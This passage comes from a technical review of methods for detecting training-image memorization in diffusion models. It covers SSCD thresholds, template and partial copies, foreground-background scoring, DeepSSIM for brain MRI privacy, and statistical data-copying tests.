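If the samples usually score higher, they are closer to the training images than those images are to one another. The team trained one model on 300 celebrity portraits and another on 3,000, and used an existing model trained on the full set of about 30,000. Most samples from the 300-image model were extremely similar to training images. With 3,000 images, the scores were much lower, though some samples were still plain copies. With the full set, the two sets of scores largely overlapped, and the team found similar faces but no identical ones.

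The baseline is better at revealing widespread copying than rare copies, which hardly change the overall distribution. Duplicates in the training data also raise the baseline. In a test with 1,000 captions from Stable Diffusion's training data, the generated images were on average much less similar to their nearest neighbours than the captions' original images were to theirs, yet the search still found samples with copied objects.

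Results on ImageNet show why a fixed threshold needs such a baseline. The team generated 1,000 samples for each of 100 classes with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The highest similarities came close to 0.65, but the researchers found no exact copies among the top matches, only very similar pictures. The highest scores came from classes with little variety, such as theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas. Across classes, the highest sample score had a correlation of 0.6 with the average similarity among the training images.

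The paper does not state which network produced these scores. If it was SSCD, the 0.5 rule would have counted some of these samples as copies. This problem is worse for medical scans because they all show much the same anatomy.

### Human artworks as a baseline

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, based their threshold on similarities between human artworks. They found the nearest neighbour of each of 2,500 of these works among others in the same style, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those similarities. An AI image counted only if it was closer to a human work than 99% of the human works were to their nearest neighbours. They then tested 2,500 images from Stable Diffusion and 2,500 from Latent Diffusion, an earlier model.

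They used three measures instead of SSCD: CLIP, a network that compares images by meaning; SSIM, which compares the structure of pixels; and LPIPS, which estimates how similar two images look to people. CLIP flagged no images, SSIM flagged one and LPIPS flagged six, all from Latent Diffusion. Each of the seven showed a different subject from its match. Five matched the same religious painting by Correggio, apparently because of its warm colours and soft texture.

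Mukherjee and Chang expected about 25 false matches per model (1%) by chance and took the lower count as evidence against systematic memorization. That estimate holds only if AI images that copy nothing resemble human artworks as much as human artworks resemble each other, but they also found that AI images and human artworks differ clearly. Images that copy nothing may therefore score well below the match threshold, so a count below 25 is weak evidence that a model did not copy.

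The search was also limited to 2,500 reference works, so it would have missed a copy of any other painting unless the copy happened to resemble one of them. The seven false matches are more informative because they show that an image can be closer to a human artwork than nearly all human artworks are to each other without copying anything recognizable.

### SSCD in late 2026

Chen, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, called SSCD the standard measure for LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, but kept a pixel measure for CIFAR-10. Papers from late 2026 still use SSCD but calculate their results from its scores in different ways.

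*Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) counts samples with a similarity above 0.7. Without mitigation, 78 of 200 samples (39%) from Stable Diffusion 1.4 exceeded this threshold. That is about 20 times the 1.88% from the same version of the model, even though the threshold is stricter. The difference probably comes mainly from the choice of prompts. The paper's own mitigation method reduced the count to zero, but with 200 samples, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%.

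Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, report an average score and no threshold. They generated eight images for each of 500 prompts already known to produce copies. By weakening a few parts of the network that respond strongly to the prompt, they reduced the average SSCD similarity from 0.51 to 0.16. These averages cannot be converted into memorization ratios, because an average of 0.51 could mean that half the images are near-perfect copies and the rest are unrelated, or that all of them are moderately similar.

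*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* also uses 500 prompts known to produce copies, with four samples each. The researchers compared every sample with all 500 known originals and reported the similarity to the closest one and the share of samples above a threshold. This catches a sample that copies another prompt's original but misses copies of training images outside the 500. The test is suited to comparing methods for preventing copying, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary prompts lead to copies.

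Another common statistic, the 95th percentile of the similarities, comes from the follow-up. *FPAN* (2025) calls it the replication score and presents it as a measure of worst-case copying. It works when copying is common, as in the follow-up's experiments with models fine-tuned on 10,000 images, where the score was 0.64 without duplicates. But if only 1.88% of samples are copies and they have the highest similarities, the 95th percentile falls among the other samples, so the copies could become more exact without changing the score.

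*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses SSCD on CIFAR-10, to label 25,000 samples from a model whose training set contained 100 images repeated 50 times each. It labeled 2,881 samples memorized, 5,104 generalized and 17,015 ambiguous. The memorized samples make up 11.5% of the total, but 36% of those with a clear label. The study trained and tested its detector only on the clear cases, so its results do not cover the 68% of samples labeled ambiguous.

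## Copies of only part of an image

A generated sample can reproduce the sofa, the room or the layout of a training image while everything else is new. A similarity score for the whole image combines the copied part with the new part, so it often misses the copy. Comparing parts of images separately finds more of these copies, but parts also match by chance more easily than whole images do.

### How new content hides a copy

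Suppose half the pixels of a sample match a training image exactly and the other half differ from it by a root-mean-square 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixel distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0^2+0.4^2}{2}}\approx0.28$$

This distance is nearly twice the 0.15 threshold that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the picture matches exactly and the rest differs by $r$, the distance is $r\sqrt{1-f}$. With $r=0.4$, the copied part must cover at least 86% of the picture for the sample to count as a copy.

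The result also depends on what the new content looks like. If a sample copies a room except for the carpet, which fills 30% of the picture, and the carpet differs from the original by 0.2, the distance is 0.11 and the sample counts as a copy. If the carpet differs by 0.4, the distance is 0.22 and the sample doesn't count, although the copied part is the same. The tiled distance is stricter still because it uses only the worst-matching tile. The one-third rule fails for another reason if the training set shows the same room with several carpets, because the two nearest training images are about equally close to the sample.

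The problem is milder with embeddings. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows samples that copy much the same region but score on opposite sides of the usual SSCD threshold of 0.5. The team generated 16 images from each of 300 prompts and labelled them by hand. SSCD's F1 score, which falls with both missed copies and false matches, was 1.000 for whole-image copies and 0.940 for partial ones.

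For samples below the SSCD threshold, one method adds a pixel distance weighted by an attention map. The map shows which parts of the picture the network links to the end of the prompt in the last denoising step, and copied regions tend to be bright in it. The F1 score for partial copies rose to 0.995, but an unweighted pixel distance had already reached 0.991, so the map added little. The weighting can also make an unrelated picture look like a copy, because such a picture usually has a dark map, which shrinks its distance.

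### Template copies

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, distinguished three kinds of copy. A matching verbatim is a near-exact copy of the image whose caption served as the prompt. A retrieval verbatim is a near-exact copy of some other training image. A template verbatim, or template copy, reproduces most of a training image but differs from it in fixed places. Many template copies reproduce images from online shops that show the same room with a series of different carpets.

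Webster started from the captions of the 2 million most-duplicated training images. Copies often appear after a single denoising step, so one run of the network per caption was enough to rank the candidates. For the top candidates, Webster generated full images and looked up their nearest neighbours in LAION-2B by embedding. A mask then hid the parts that vary between near-duplicates:

$$L=\min_{k,j}\left\|m\odot(x_k-g_j)\right\|^2$$

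Here $g_j$ is the sample from random seed $j$, $x_k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and the mask $m$ is zero wherever the template varies. In the half-copied example, setting the mask to zero over the new half reduces the distance from 0.28 to zero.

| Model | Near-duplicates removed before training | Matching | Retrieval | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
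| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

These counts are not rates, and the searches differed between models. Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only with prompts that had ranked highly for Stable Diffusion 1, and entered only about 100 of those prompts into Midjourney, by hand. Pictures that only DeepFloyd IF or Midjourney copies would therefore not appear in the table.

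From version 1 to version 2 of Stable Diffusion, matching copies fell from 71 to 4, but template copies fell only from 45 to 21. Webster's explanation is that ordinary duplicate removal misses templates, because the pictures are duplicates only when the mask is applied. Duplicate removal may not account for all of the drop in matching copies. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that version 1 pads short prompts by repeating the end-of-text marker, and that these repeats strongly promote copying. Version 2 has a different text encoder, which does not repeat the marker.

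The masked distance still works only if the copied part is in the same place in both images. Webster shows obvious copies that the rule missed because they were cropped slightly differently or slightly distorted, and notes that copied patches often appear elsewhere in the picture. The rule also produced false matches on textures and plain backgrounds, and Webster removed these matches by hand.

### How the prompt lists became test sets

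Webster released lists of 500 candidate prompts per model. According to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), the list for Stable Diffusion 1 has 86 matching, 30 retrieval and 229 template prompts. The other 155 have no label because Webster's evaluation found no copy. For Stable Diffusion 2, 281 of the 500 have no label. The lists contain far more template prompts than the table has templates, probably because many prompts lead to the same template.

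Later researchers made the first list the standard test set for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, as Kim and No point out, typically treated all 500 prompts as memorized. If none of the 155 unlabelled prompts leads to a copy, a perfect detector would appear to miss 31% of the cases. Some of these 155 prompts may well lead to copies that Webster's rule missed. But Kim and No also found prompts that produce a copy only with certain random seeds, and others whose output matches a training image other than the intended one.

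Researchers have also regrouped the prompts in ways that change what "template" means. *Finding NeMo* (2024) generates ten images per prompt and labels the prompt verbatim if the highest SSCD similarity to the original exceeds 0.7, and template otherwise, so even a prompt whose images copy nothing is labeled template. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) groups the copies as exact or partial. For experiments that need the original images, it drops prompts whose originals are no longer accessible, which leaves 454 of the 500.

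Kim and No built a stricter set of 458 prompts, made up of Webster's 86 matching prompts and 372 from another collection. Each of the 372 had to reproduce a single training image with an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5 for all ten seeds. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out template copies.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, report that about 85% of the memorized prompts on the list for Stable Diffusion 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a carpet brand. A method that works on pictures of rooms with plain floors can therefore score well on this list and do much worse on other partial copies.

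### Foreground Background Memorization

A template label does not show which part of an image the model copied. This matters because copying a copyrighted figure may be harmful, even though copying a plain backdrop usually is not. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) therefore scores the foreground and background separately.

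Their method, FB-Mem, first runs a segmentation network on the sample and on the training image to separate foreground from background. It then computes three similarities, for the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds. The measure is MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. The method checks the scores in a fixed order against a threshold $\tau$:

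1. If the whole-image score reaches $\tau$, the sample is a verbatim copy.
2. Otherwise, if the foreground score reaches $\tau$, it is a foreground copy.
3. Otherwise, if the background score reaches $\tau$, it is a background copy.
4. If no score reaches $\tau$, the sample is not memorized.

Because of this order, a sample counts only as a foreground copy if its foreground and background both match but its whole-image score is below the threshold. At the same threshold, FB-Mem flags every sample that whole-image MS-SSIM flags, plus those in which only one part matches, so its memorization ratio is never lower.

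The team generated five images from each of Webster's 500 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared all 2,500 with the 498 original images they could still obtain. They then repeated the test after applying published methods for removing memorization. Most methods eliminated over 90% of the verbatim copies and much of the background copying, but foreground copies persisted. Under a whole-image rule, the methods would have appeared to nearly solve the problem. The team also ran the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and saw little memorization, but they caution that the newer model may have memorized different prompts.

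### Several training images from one prompt

Di and colleagues compared each sample with all 498 originals instead of only the one paired with its prompt. Many prompts produced copies of several training images. When they raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 20, a single prompt matched up to 17 different originals. Comparing the samples with the paired image alone could have found at most one of these.

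The carpet prompts suggest how this happens. With the same random seed, six different "Shaw Floors" prompts produced nearly the same 20 pictures in the same order. The model apparently responds to these prompts in much the same way, so the room that appears depends on the starting noise rather than the carpet's name.

Seventeen matched images may show fewer than 17 different scenes. FB-Mem assigns each sample to the original with the highest score, and several originals may show the same room with different carpets. Training-set coverage would count each matched original separately, although someone interested in distinct copied content might count them as one.

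### When parts match by chance

Comparing only part of an image can produce false matches. Two unrelated product photographs on white can have almost identical backgrounds, and two ordinary chairs can look much alike once the rooms around them are removed. Split-product scores, which match parts of an embedding, can also produce false matches for common objects.

FB-Mem may create false matches. Its formula sets everything outside the chosen region to zero, so both images become black there. If MS-SSIM is an average over the full frame, the black areas count as perfect matches, and two unrelated objects that fill the same tenth of the frame could score around 0.9. To guard against failed segmentation, Di and colleagues compare the entire sample with one region of the training image when the foreground fills at most 3% or at least 97% of the sample. This rule does not apply to objects that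 fill a tenth of the frame.

As a control, the paper applies FB-Mem to 2,500 images from 500 random LAION prompts outside the memorized set. It plots the resulting classes but gives no false-match rate, so it is hard to tell how many of the foreground copies that survived the removal methods are real. A model that no longer copies a particular backpack will still draw a backpack when prompted for one, and the new backpack may resemble the original enough to be counted as a match.

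The team labelled 1,500 samples from 300 prompts by hand as verbatim copies, template copies or not memorized, and used the labels to choose a similarity measure. But they tested only whole-image scores, and the labels do not separate foreground from background, so the check does not show how often FB-Mem's foreground and background classes are right. The labellers also looked at no more than ten candidate originals per sample, picked out by FB-Mem and SSCD, so they could have missed copies that both methods ranked low.

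| Whole-image score | Template copies found at a 1% false-positive rate | Accuracy at preset thresholds, template copies against non-copies |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 30.0% | 77.9% |
| MS-SSIM | 85.6% | 65.1% |
| SSCD | 99.3% | 66.1% |

SSCD's scores separated template copies from non-copies almost perfectly, but its accuracy at the preset thresholds was only 66.1%. The errors on these images came mainly from the thresholds, not from scoring whole images. A lower threshold might find most of the template copies without segmentation, at least in a search of 498 images, but in a search of millions it would produce many more chance matches.

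The team chose MS-SSIM partly for speed. Comparing one sample with 500 originals took 24 seconds with MS-SSIM and more than five minutes with SSCD. That advantage should disappear in a larger study, because SSCD embeddings only need to be computed once per image. Somepalli and colleagues used SSCD to search 12 million training images.

Kim and Lee look for copied regions without comparing the sample with any training image. They measure how much each pixel can vary in the model's output. Copied regions barely vary, but neither does the background when the prompt specifies a black one. They scored the measure by its overlap with Webster's template masks, where 1 is perfect. On template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it scored 0.586, only slightly above the 0.560 for marking the whole image as copied. Subtracting the same measurement made with an empty prompt removed most of the false regions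 and raised the overlap to 0.899.

Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, use a different test to separate plain regions from copied ones. They add up the weights the network gives to noisy pixels when it estimates each pixel. If it estimates each pixel of a blank wall by averaging $N$ noisy pixels, each noisy pixel has a weight of $1/N$. A pixel's own noisy value then has little effect on its estimate, as in a copied region. But the wall's weights add up to 1, while in a region the model has fully memorized, the weights and their sum are all close to zero. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the median sum was 0.88 in images without copies and 0.41 inside copied templates.

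Even so, plain studio backgrounds caused false alarms. The overlap was 0.969 on template copies but 0.619 when half the test images contained no copy. Marking nothing in that mix would score 0.5. Adding a first step that decides whether the image contains any copy raised the result to 0.975. On Realistic Vision, however, that step wrongly rejected 26.5% of the whole-image copies.

The same team also pasted a watermark, in a known location and covering about 4% of the picture, into 10% of 70,000 training portraits. It reappeared in about 4.5% of the samples. A whole-image rule would be very unlikely to flag these samples, because the rest of each portrait can be new. But a model that sampled fairly from its training data would have produced the watermark 10% of the time, so a real match in part of an image can reflect a common feature of the training data without the model having memorized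 any single picture.

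## Brain scans and other images that look alike

Medical scans of the same body part share their anatomy and framing, so a measure built for photographs can wrongly count two patients' scans as copies. Pixel measures miss copies that are rotated or shifted. DeepSSIM, a network trained on brain scans, avoids most errors of both kinds in its developers' tests, but the results depend heavily on how people labelled the copies.

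### Two patients alike, one patient rotated

*A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, which introduced DeepSSIM, tested an SSCD rule on pairs of real and generated scans. The rule found every duplicate, but only 29% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates, so its count was 3.4 times the true number.

In a later test by Scardace and colleagues, pixel distance found about 322 of 385 exact duplicates when the scans were aligned, but only about six after random flips, small rotations and changes of contrast.

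Dar and colleagues trained some of their models on scans that were randomly flipped or rotated by up to 5 degrees, and these models generated flipped and rotated copies of patients' scans.

Scardace and colleagues count such copies because the anatomy can still identify the patient. They cite earlier work that matched brain scans to individuals with 100% accuracy. Puglisi, Eshaghi and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBrainPrint*, built a search tool that retrieves brain scans of the same patient from large collections. Someone who already has one scan of a patient could run a similar search on a published synthetic dataset and learn clinical details from the copy. Missing a copy is therefore worse for a hospital than discarding a synthetic image over a false match, because a missed copy can expose a patient.

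### How SSIM compares two images

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images through small windows at the same position in each. For windows $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

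The covariance makes SSIM sensitive to fine anatomy, but also to position. If a pattern of one-pixel-wide light and dark stripes shifts by one pixel, every light stripe lies over a dark one in the original, so the covariance changes sign and the score drops from 1 to nearly −1, although the pattern is the same.

### Learning to predict SSIM

DeepSSIM is designed to keep SSIM's sensitivity to anatomy without its sensitivity to position. For each training pair, the software rotates and shifts the generated scan $I_b$ to line up with the real scan $I_a$, then computes their SSIM, $s_{ab}$, which serves as the target. It then applies random flips (horizontal and vertical), rotations and contrast changes separately to each scan in the original pair.

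The network turns each altered scan into an embedding of 256 numbers, $v_a$ and $v_b$. Training reduces the squared difference between the similarity of the embeddings and the target:

$$\left(\frac{v_a\cdot v_b}{\|v_a\|\,\|v_b\|}-s_{ab}\right)^2$$

The network receives the altered scans, but its target comes from the aligned ones, so it can only predict the target well by ignoring the alterations. Like SSCD, the network processes each image only once. Comparing all 144.5 million pairs in the study therefore took 67 seconds, while SSIM took about ten hours.

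### The test on 2,195 brain scans

To obtain many copies, the researchers trained a diffusion model on the middle slice from each of 2,195 brain MRI scans, under conditions that encourage memorization. They repeated each slice between one and 15 times in the training data and gave it a unique caption with the scan's ID number and the patient's age and sex. They then generated 30 images per caption, 65,850 in all.

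The test paired each real slice with six generated ones: the three closest matches under FSIM, another measure of structure, and three chosen at random. Three experts labelled the 13,170 pairs as duplicate, similar or different, where "similar" meant a strong resemblance with small anatomical differences. DeepSSIM classified a pair as a duplicate if it scored 0.85 or more, and as similar if it scored from 0.6 up to 0.85.

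The table gives the macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The last two columns are for duplicates altered by random flips, rotations and contrast changes. SemDeDup removes duplicates from training sets, and here it uses embeddings from a network trained on medical images.

| Method | Macro F1, aligned | Macro F1, misaligned | Duplicates found, misaligned | Flagged pairs that were duplicates, misaligned |
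|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 99.98% | 30.3% | 1.5% | 94.7% |
| DeepSSIM | 81.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| SSCD rule | 29.5% | 30.8% | 99.9% | 31.6% |
| Dar and colleagues' method | 26.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 80.4% |
| SemDeDup | 25.4% | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

Misalignment barely affected DeepSSIM, while SSIM lost almost all its ability to find duplicates. A version of DeepSSIM retrained on chest X-rays did nearly as well, with macro F1 scores of 77.3% and 76.4%.

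The comparison with the other methods is less fair. Dar and colleagues' method has no "similar" category, so it scores zero for that label and could not exceed 67% even if it were perfect on the other two. The SSCD rule used thresholds chosen for ordinary pictures. According to the abstract of the conference version, existing metrics "often overestimate memorization". That fits the SSCD rule, but Dar and colleagues' method found under 2% of the duplicates and would have badly underestimated memorization. It had found more than 80% in their own hand-labelled checks, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

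### What DeepSSIM++ changed

Four of the five authors published DeepSSIM++ in September 2026. Its random alterations also include shifts, zooming, noise and gradual changes in brightness across the scan. The new network combines features from four of its stages, from fine detail to overall shape, while the old one used only the last stage. Combining these features reduced the average error in predicting SSIM by 20%, more than any other design change.

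They also relabelled the test under stricter definitions. In an exact duplicate, every anatomical structure must match exactly. A near-duplicate has local differences but is still recognizable as the same anatomy. This time they used the same kind of data to tune the thresholds for the old DeepSSIM and for the alternatives to SSIM based on SSCD and pixel distance.

| Method | Macro F1, aligned | Macro F1, altered | Exact duplicates found, aligned | Exact duplicates found, altered |
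|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 93.9% | 29.5% | 77.7% | 0% |
| Pixel distance | 81.6% | 31.1% | 83.6% | 1.6% |
| SSCD | 66.2% | 41.8% | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSSIM | 68.3% | 67.2% | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.8% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 58.5% |

With its original thresholds, SSCD had scored 2.9% on the aligned pairs. Tuning raised this to 66.2%, so much of DeepSSIM's lead in the first study probably came from the thresholds. Pixel distance scored within about three points of DeepSSIM++ on aligned scans. A simpler measure might therefore be enough for a hospital that aligns its scans and trains without flips or rotations.

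On altered scans, DeepSSIM++ found 91% of the exact duplicates, compared with 59% for the old DeepSSIM and 28% for SSCD. Each method's threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of the other pairs.

At its chosen thresholds, DeepSSIM++ missed 31% of the exact duplicates on aligned scans and 42% on altered ones, but it labelled most of the missed scans as near-duplicates. The published figures imply that it missed only about 9% of exact and near-duplicates combined, in either setting. The combined count is better for assessing privacy, because a near-duplicate may still identify the patient.

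Scardace and colleagues warn that another dataset may need new thresholds. For example, the old DeepSSIM's macro F1 on the aligned pairs rose from 41.3% with its original thresholds to 68.3% after tuning.

### Who decides what counts as a copy

In the first test, SSIM disagreed with the experts on only a few of the 13,170 aligned pairs. Good alignment explains why SSIM worked well, but it hardly explains why SSIM's thresholds almost exactly matched the line three people drew between "similar" and "duplicate". The labels may have followed SSIM more closely than an independent judgement of anatomy would have.

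Experts can disagree about what counts as an exact copy. Dar and colleagues asked two experts to grade 25 brain scans that their method had flagged as copies. One found no exact copies and the other found 12, mostly because they disagreed about whether small structural differences mattered. The first expert rejected only three of the 25 as copies of any kind, and the second rejected only one. Dar and colleagues report that, on average across seven diffusion models, 68.7% of samples were copies and 37.2% of training scans were memorized. Those averages include many imperfect copies.

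The definition also made a large difference in the DeepSSIM studies. The published error rates imply that about 23% of pairs were duplicates in the first test and 4.4% were exact duplicates in the second. Both tests took half their pairs from the closest matches and half at random, so the stricter definition probably explains most of the drop. The three observers in the second test agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement), which shows that people can apply the stricter definition consistently, although a different one might suit a privacy audit better.

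In *RELICT-NI*, Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025) had two senior raters judge whether 50 generated head CT scans and 50 generated scans of the brain's arteries were copies of training images. The raters initially agreed on 92% of the CT scans and 82% of the artery scans. They found 45 copies among the CT scans and five among the artery scans. Every whole-image measure, including SSIM, could perfectly separate the copied CT scans from the rest. On the artery scans, the whole-image measures stayed below 72% balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of copies and non-copies classified correctly), while comparing only the outlines of the arteries reached 80%.

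The artery result is rough because there were only five copies, and detecting one more or one fewer changes the balanced accuracy by ten points. The raters also saw only the training scan with the smallest pixel error. For all 50 artery scans, the other measures picked a different scan as the closest, so the raters could have missed copies that had shifted position.

*A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) tests its measure on MRI datasets with a known percentage of duplicates, altered in typical ways, so the labels are certain. The paper reports near-perfect detection of individual duplicates. However, a rotated original is probably easier to recognize than a model-generated copy, which may be blurred or lack small structures.

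### Which of SSIM's errors carry over

DeepSSIM learns from aligned scans, so it avoids SSIM's worst error. Other errors can pass into the network because it learns to reproduce them. Shared black background counts as a perfect match, for example, a weakness that FB-Mem may also have. If the average covers the whole frame and 40% of it is black in both scans, two brains that score only 0.4 elsewhere score

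$$0.4\times1+0.6\times0.4=0.64$$

That would count as "similar" under DeepSSIM's original threshold, but not under DeepSSIM++'s threshold of 0.76. Choosing thresholds on brain scans corrects for this on average, but the amount of background varies with the size of the patient's brain.

Both DeepSSIM papers cite a study which found that SSIM also stays fairly stable as the quality of a brain scan visibly declines. They present this as an advantage, because a blurred copy is still counted. But a measure that changes little when detail is lost may also miss details that distinguish two patients.

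DeepSSIM probably also misses many similarities in small structures, because it is trained to match SSIM. In the artery scans, SSIM missed similarities that the vessel outlines showed. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* found that synthetic tumours resembled training examples more closely than synthetic healthy anatomy did. An image with a copied tumour in an otherwise new brain could have a low SSIM, and DeepSSIM would learn to give it a low score.

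### From pairs to a ratio

DeepSSIM's developers use it to measure training-set coverage. Even a rare error on single pairs can inflate the coverage figure, because each training scan has 65,850 chances of a false match. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 scored as a duplicate, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{65{,}850}\approx48\%$$

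A test with 13,170 pairs cannot measure an error rate that low. The study also gives no coverage figure for its own model, so it supports using DeepSSIM to compare scans more than using it to measure how much a model memorized.

Chen and colleagues, whose similarity thresholds the SSCD rule used, define two scores for a whole set of samples. Let $x_1,\dots,x_M$ be the samples, $y_j$ the training images, and $\gamma$ a similarity such as SSCD's. For a band of similarities from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the Average Memorization Score (AMS) and the Unique Memorization Score (UMS) are

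$$\text{AMS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j\gamma(x_i,y_j)\in[\alpha,\beta]\right]$$

$$\text{UMS}=\frac{1}{M}\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{M}\left\{j:\gamma(x_i,y_j)\in[\alpha,\beta]\right\}\right|$$

The AMS is the share of samples whose best match falls in the band. Scardace and colleagues describe it as an average across several thresholds, but the original formula averages over samples and gives a separate score for each band. The UMS is the number of different training images matched, divided by the number of samples. Multiplying the UMS by the number of samples and dividing by the number of training images gives coverage.

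Suppose two hospitals each publish 1,000 synthetic scans. Hospital A's set includes 100 copies of real scans from five patients, and hospital B's includes 40 copies, each from a different patient.

| | Samples that are copies | Patients copied | AMS | UMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hospital B | 40 | 40 | 4% | 4% |

Hospital A's model looks worse by the AMS, but hospital B has exposed eight times as many patients.

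Chen and colleagues' results include such a reversal between two models trained on different sets of celebrity portraits. For SSCD similarities from 0.4 to 0.5, the first model had an AMS of 11.7% and a UMS of 2.1%, while the second had 5.0% and 4.2% from nearly the same number of samples. But this band is below the usual threshold for a copy, so many of the matches may only be similar faces. Above 0.6, the first model had an AMS of 0.044% and the second had no matches.

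## Twenty-nine generators tested against held-out images

A count of close matches means little unless we know how many a model would produce without copying. Researchers can estimate that number by checking whether the model's samples are closer to its training images than to held-out ones. In *The Null Is the Hard Part* (October 2026), Sushovan Majhi and Pramita Bagchi applied several versions of this comparison to 29 small image generators. Every version detected the four generators that copied heavily. Most versions also flagged some generators that copied little or nothing, because samples can be closer to the training images without copying any.

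### Null distributions and p-values

Suppose that, given equal numbers of training and held-out images, 300 of a model's 500 samples are closest to a training image. Whether 300 is a lot depends on how this number varies among models that have memorized nothing. The distribution of a score among such models is its null distribution, and the p-value is the probability that a score drawn from it is at least as extreme as the observed one. If 2% of the null distribution lies at 300 or above, the p-value is 0.02.

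Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis, here that the model has memorized nothing, when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. If the null distribution is right, they will wrongly reject this hypothesis for at most 5% of the models that have memorized nothing. The p-value is not the probability that a model has memorized nothing, and it does not measure how much a model copied. Its accuracy also depends on the null distribution, which can be defined in more than one way.

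### The data-copying test

In *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020), Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta tried to detect models that output slight variations of their training data. Marion and Wu later found on CIFAR-10 that a Fréchet distance hardly changed even when a model did little more than return its training set.

Their test finds the distance from each sample, and from each held-out image, to the nearest training image. It then pairs every sample with every held-out image and counts the pairs in which the sample is farther from the training set. With $M$ samples, $K$ held-out images and a count of $U$, the score is

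$$Z_U=\frac{U-MK/2}{\sqrt{MK(M+K+1)/12}}$$

If a sample and a held-out image are equally likely to be the closer one, $U$ is about half the number of pairs, and $Z_U$ approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In this test, a strongly negative score counts as copying and a strongly positive one as underfitting, meaning the model has not learned the data well.

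A model may copy some kinds of image and underfit others. So Meehan and colleagues also group the images into clusters, calculate $Z_U$ in each cluster, and average the results into a score called $C_T$. For one model of handwritten digits, one cluster scored −8.54 and another +3.30.

They distinguish copying from over-representation, in which a model produces some kind of picture too often. A model that draws only cats, but always new ones, over-represents cats without copying.

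### Negative scores without copying

The test can give a strongly negative score to a model that never used the training data. Majhi and Bagchi drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution. Their model drew 500 samples from a narrower normal distribution with the same centre, so the samples clustered where the data are densest. The average distance to the nearest training point was 1.77 for the samples and 2.14 for the held-out points. The score was −9.8, which means that the sample was closer than the held-out point in about 74% of pairs. Under the normal null distribution, the p-value is $4\times10^{-23}$.

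Another model did copy a fifth of its samples from the training points but scored only −3.7, so any cut-off that flagged it would also flag the narrow model.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, had already found the same weakness. In their test on two-dimensional data drawn from five clusters, a model that output only the cluster centres had a $C_T$ of −16.14, not far from the −25.26 of a model that returned training points. They also scored 13 CIFAR-10 generators, and the scores hardly changed when they replaced the training images with test images that the generators could not have memorized.

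Stein and colleagues got better results when they reversed the comparison and measured the distance from each real point to its nearest sample. The model of cluster centres then scored −0.86 and the copier −16.71. But on the CIFAR-10 generators, even this version did not track the measured memorization ratio well, and they recommended searching directly for copies with the adaptive distance.

The weakness also casts doubt on one of Meehan and colleagues' findings. BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, has a setting that restricts it to its most typical outputs. It scored well below zero until the researchers had almost fully relaxed this restriction. Typical outputs lie where the data are dense, so these scores are weak evidence that BigGAN copied.

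The opposite error occurs when poor samples offset copies in the score. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a model of two crescent-shaped clouds of points that repeated 20 of its 2,000 training points almost exactly and otherwise output a blurred version of the data. The blurred samples lay farther from the training set than held-out points did, which raised the score. The data-copying test detected no copying even when 40% of the samples were copies, if the data was not divided into clusters. With 20 clusters, it detected copying once copies reached 30% of the samples.

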